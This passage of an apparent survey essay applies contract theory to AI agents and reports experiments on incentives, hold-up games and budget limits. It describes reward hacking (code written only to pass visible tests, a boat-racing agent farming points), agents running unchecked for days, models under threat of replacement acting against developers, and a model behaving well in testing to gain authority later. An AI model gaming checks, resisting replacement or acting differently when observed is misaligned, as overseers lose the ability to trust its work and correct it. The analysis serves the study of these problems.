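Repeated attempts with the same model may also be related. A success rate of 50% could mean that Sonnet has an even chance on every attempt at every bug, or that it always fixes the same half of the bugs and never the others. As in the earlier examples of related attempts, the client needs to know the success rate after a failure, which the benchmark averages do not provide.

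The provider may also be wrong about which attempt works. In Ezra and colleagues' model, the agent sees the value of each result before handing one over, but a coding agent may see only that its code passes the available tests. More attempts then give it more chances to find code that passes those tests without fixing the bug. A client who pays for several attempts therefore needs a final check that the provider cannot see in advance, and could use Saig and colleagues' method to decide when a more expensive check is worthwhile.

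A provider can also combine tools on a single attempt, for example by searching the codebase, writing extra tests and having a second model review the code. The provider then chooses a set of actions, as in *Combinatorial Contracts*. If the review mostly finds errors that the tests would also catch, the two are substitutes, like the proofread and the edit.

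## Whether AI agents fit the model of a paid agent

In the contracts for AI services, the agent was the company that runs the AI system. The system itself could also be the agent, since it chooses what to try and when to stop, and its user often sees only the result. But the theory also assumes that the agent bears the costs of its actions, values the payment, knows the probabilities, finds its best response and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

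Whether an AI system meets these conditions depends on what counts as payment. One kind is money that the client pays to an operator. In that case the conditions apply to the operator, and the AI system is part of the operator's equipment. A second kind is the reward in training, a score used to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It shapes the system only during training. A third kind is an incentive described in a prompt, such as a promised share of the profit. The model receives no money, so the promise matters only if the model acts as though it wanted the money.

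### Costs that the agent does not bear

An AI system does not pay for the computing it uses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four AI agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days before anyone noticed. The bill came to $47,000.

In the set-based model, an agent without costs takes every action that increases the expected reward, however small the agent's share of that reward, so the risk is that it does too much work rather than too little. A designer can correct this by subtracting a penalty for compute use from the training score.

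This also removes the main trade-off in the theory, because the designer gives up nothing by awarding a training score. In the earlier example with three separate actions, the principal paid for only two of them and earned 0.25. A designer can instead set the score equal to the total reward minus the total cost. An agent that maximises this score takes all three actions, and the designer keeps the full welfare of 0.4. The designer doesn't have to choose what share of the reward to pay the agent, but must still write a score that matches what they want.

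### Do models act on a stated incentive?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested incentives described in a prompt. Two agents each choose an option in their own case, which contains a hidden unsafe option. An agent can either use its turn to answer a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pay a fee to learn the unsafe option in the other agent's case and then post a warning.

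In one experiment, a script controlled the partner so that the team succeeded if the model bought the information and failed otherwise. Team success was worth 1, and the model received a share α of it. Buying the information earned the model α minus a fee of k but meant giving up 0.35, so a model maximizing only its own payoff would buy it once α reached 0.35 + k. The freelancer's formula gives the same threshold when the lost 0.35 is counted as a cost along with the fee, since buying raised the chance of success from 0 to 1.

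Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees and a range of shares. Three models switched close to the predicted share. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each of these three bought the information.

| Model | Share 0.05 below the boundary | Share at the boundary | Share 0.05 above the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
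| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, bought the information more than half the time throughout the range. Fable 5 bought it in 97.9% of the decisions in which buying left it worse off. It correctly identified the better-paying action every time Malenfant asked, so it had not misread the payoffs. In some of its written reasons, it acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

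Opus 4.8 also bought the information in 46.3% of all its losing decisions, but in only 14.8% of those just below the boundary. It was therefore more likely to buy when the loss was larger. A model that only weighed its payment against its cost would buy less often as the loss grew.

A principal might welcome a model that does useful work for too little pay, but the same model can behave differently in another setting. When Malenfant removed the script and let the models play the whole game, Fable 5 acquired the information 55.6% of the time when it was free and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. Its teams never succeeded at any fee.

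In the whole game, an agent that expected its partner to buy the information would gain from buying it too only if the fee was at most 0.15. The two agents together would gain at fees up to 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the information 98.9% of the time at 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. It had followed its own payoff closely in the scripted test, but in the whole game it acted closer to what was best for the pair.

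### Looking several moves ahead

A sequential contract also requires the agent to anticipate later moves. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, using a seller who can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the product is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the product, but a court could not verify it, so the contract cannot make payment depend on the adaptation.

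If the buyer names the price after the seller has adapted the product, the buyer can offer almost nothing, so a seller who foresees this does not adapt it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played 1,440 games under five sets of rules. Hoppe and Schmitz had tested four of those sets with people in 2011, using the same numbers in euros.

| Rule after the seller's decision | Predicted to adapt | People who adapted | AI sellers that adapted |
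|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer names a price | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale takes place at $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The models might have remembered the answer to a textbook problem, so the researchers also changed the numbers. In one version, the buyer would exercise the option even if the seller didn't adapt the product, so adapting it was a waste of money. None of the 48 AI sellers in these games adapted it. In a separate experiment, removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change any seller's decision to adapt.

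Smaller models did much worse in one game, where the investor also set the price. The best possible payoff averaged $137,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of it by an average of $88,900 and Claude Haiku 5.5 by $31,800. When the prompt explained how the other side would react, these shortfalls dropped to $37,200 and $5,100. The two larger models made the best choice in all 768 decisions. A contract that works for a strong model may therefore fail if a cheaper one replaces it.

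Older models differ in a similar way. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff.

Models may also write different contracts than people do. Yao and colleagues report that Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) found that language models in the role of principal chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on trust and a bonus. Reasoning models did so even more. In the experiments in *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007), a voluntary bonus motivated people better than an enforceable incentive when some players were fair-minded. A voluntary bonus would not work between two agents that only maximise their own payoffs, because the principal would never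 pay it and the agent would know this.

These experiments are an easy test of the best-response assumption, because the prompts state the rules and payoffs and the agents have only a few possible moves. They do not test whether a model can find the best of 2³⁰ sets of actions.

### Unknown probabilities and broken ties

An agent on a real project has to estimate its chance of success. If each attempt costs the agent 0.1 and success pays 0.2, it should try again only if that chance is at least one half. An agent that believes the chance is 0.6 when it is really 0.3 will keep trying at an expected loss, and one that makes the opposite mistake will stop too early. The simulated provider in Sreenivas and Larson learned good responses over 2,000 rounds, but an agent on a one-off project doesn't have repeated rounds to learn from.

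Models break ties differently. At the exact boundary in Malenfant's scripted test, Opus 4.8 always did the work that helped the team and Nemotron almost never did. Yao and colleagues found a similar difference in games where the seller would neither gain nor lose by signing a contract. Opus 5.5 signed 15 of 16 such contracts, and GPT-6.1 Sol signed none of 32.

Paying slightly more than the calculated share is therefore especially important with an untested model. A margin of 0.05 was enough for Nemotron.

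It may also be unclear in whose favour an agent should break ties. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms and advertisers can act as "shadow principals" who shape an agent's goals without the user's knowledge. A shopping agent that favours an advertiser's products is like an estate agent who earns a larger bonus on some houses. In theory, the user could offer enough to offset the bonus, but only if they knew about it. Stocker and Lehr therefore argue for better ways to measure whose interests an agent serves.

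### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function a designer gives an AI system with a contract between people. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. People rarely manage to write one because they cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions face similar obstacles, and they do not know how to train AI systems to pursue some goals.

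An agent can therefore meet the terms of its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The program learned to circle a group of targets to collect points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a human agent arrives with their own interests, whereas the designer chooses an AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system have the same goal. But if the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, a system that maximises that reward will act against the designer's interests, much as a self-interested contractor would. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws the same parallel, and adds that even if AI agents are optimisers, we cannot be sure what they optimise. Results like those of Yao and colleagues show only that a model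 can pursue a goal well, which leaves open whether it has the right goal.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and someone then puts a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, although the contract does not mention it, because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a reliable solution will need AI systems that can consult these outside norms, because no list of norms would cover every case. A broken vase might not matter, for instance, if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

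They also draw on the economics of agents with several tasks. Rewarding a teacher for test scores can take time away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so it can be better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable task. For an AI system, they suggest broadening the reward instead where possible. A program that labels photographs for a social network could also earn rewards for the network's size and lose them for bad publicity. They compare this to selling the firm to the agent, the solution that limited liability ruled out for the freelancer. An AI system needs no money to "buy" the project, but the designer still has to specify everything that makes the project valuable.

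### Can payment for results fill the gaps?

One reply is that contract theory already deals with behaviour nobody can observe or list in advance. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues suggest paying a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement, so the principal does not have to describe good marketing. Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts holds even if the agent knows methods the principal has never considered.

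But the guarantee covers only the quantity the agent receives a share of. A contract based on clicks guarantees a minimum number of clicks, which may be worth little to the principal.

Suppose a user pays a coding agent t whenever its code passes the available tests. An honest fix costs the agent 0.3 and passes with probability 0.8. Code written only to pass the tests costs 0.05, passes with probability 0.9 and is worthless to the user. On average, the agent earns 0.8t − 0.3 from the honest fix and 0.9t − 0.05 from the fake one. It therefore earns more from the fake fix at every payment, and the difference grows as t rises.

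Better measurement solves the problem. If the user adds tests that the agent cannot see in advance, the fake might pass only 10% of the time. A payment of 0.375 is then just enough to get the honest fix, and the user gains 0.5 on average if a working fix is worth 1. But accurate evaluation can be expensive, so Saig and colleagues use it selectively.

In Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method rewrote the models' prompts to raise their scores in the warning game. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it bought information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most attractive option in the practice cases was always the unsafe one. The new prompts instructed the agents to skip it and take the next best, which made the warnings unnecessary.

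The teams did choose correctly, so Muse did not fake this result. A principal who wanted only those results would have been glad to get them without the fee. The problem appeared when Malenfant changed which options were unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when attractiveness no longer predicted danger, and to zero when the least attractive option was the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two conditions.

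Malenfant then designed a training method that gives credit for buying information only when doing so improves the result. It uses sets of cases that look identical but hide different dangers, so no shortcut works for all of them. With the resulting prompts, Muse and Opus 4.8 bought the information and succeeded every time under all three conditions.

When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, an agent could choose correctly without a warning. Opus still paid for the information every time, although the information never improved the score. Training that rewards particular work can thus produce an agent that keeps doing that work after it has stopped being useful.

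### Teams of AI agents as principals and agents

Many AI systems now have a supervising agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the supervisor is a principal that lacks information its workers have. Each worker has read material that the supervisor has not, its internal computation is hard to interpret, and its explanations may leave out how it reached an answer. They also cite simulations in which models under threat of replacement acted against their developers' wishes. They conclude that such systems can have both hidden information and conflicting goals, the two conditions for a principal-agent problem.

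Their framework covers hidden type as well as hidden effort. For example, a model might behave well during testing to gain more authority later. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and the usual remedy is better screening before the principal delegates anything.

The argument is more convincing as a diagnosis of the problem than as a case for payment. In the formulas that Rauba and colleagues use, an agent's payoff is the sum of its own preferences and a transfer. This makes sense for a contractor who values money, but it is unclear what a supervisor could transfer to a model whose supposed goal is to avoid replacement. A supervisor can also record every tool a worker uses, which a client usually cannot do with a freelancer. The worker's actions are then visible but laborious to check, so contracts with inspections fit better than contracts that pay only for results. Rauba and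 colleagues object that a worker might distort the records it produces, but it cannot easily distort a log kept by the surrounding software.

### Limits that software enforces

Ye and Tan use "contract" differently. Theirs specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resources, time limit, and conditions for success and for stopping. It might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 in spending. The agent must stop when it reaches any of these limits, even if the task is unfinished. An agent that delegates part of a task must divide its own budget, so the parts never total more than the original limit.

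An enforced limit does not require the agent to value anything. In this theory's terms, it removes some of the agent's options, whereas a payment changes how the agent ranks them. A budget stated only in a prompt is closer to a request. Ye and Tan cite research in which models used 68% fewer tokens when told their token budget, with accuracy falling by less than 5%, but they often exceeded the budget when it was tight.

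In Ye and Tan's experiments, contracts reduced token use by 90% in workflows that repeat a step many times, and no group of agents exceeded its shared budget. This is good evidence that the limits hold. The contracts are less clearly new in practice, since all eight agent frameworks they compared already offered time limits and a maximum number of steps. Ye and Tan combine cost, deadlines and conditions for success in one agreement that also applies to delegated work.

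Limits can also rule out good plans. In the earlier coding example, trying Sonnet first and Opus only if Sonnet fails costs about $0.43 on average but $0.70 when both are needed. If a fix is worth $5 and the attempts are independent, the plan's expected net value is about $3.59. A spending limit of $0.60 rules it out because the limit must cover the most expensive case, even though the average cost is lower. If the agent can try each model only once, the best remaining plan is Opus alone, with an expected net value of about $2.51. A payment based on results would let the agent weigh average costs instead.

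A limit also doesn't make the agent use its budget well. In the example with the fake fix, if the budget were too small for a real fix, the fake would be the only way to pass the tests. Restricting the agent's tools can do more. If the fake depends on editing the test files, the user can deny the agent permission to change them, which removes that option at any level of payment. The user still has to know about the shortcut to block it.
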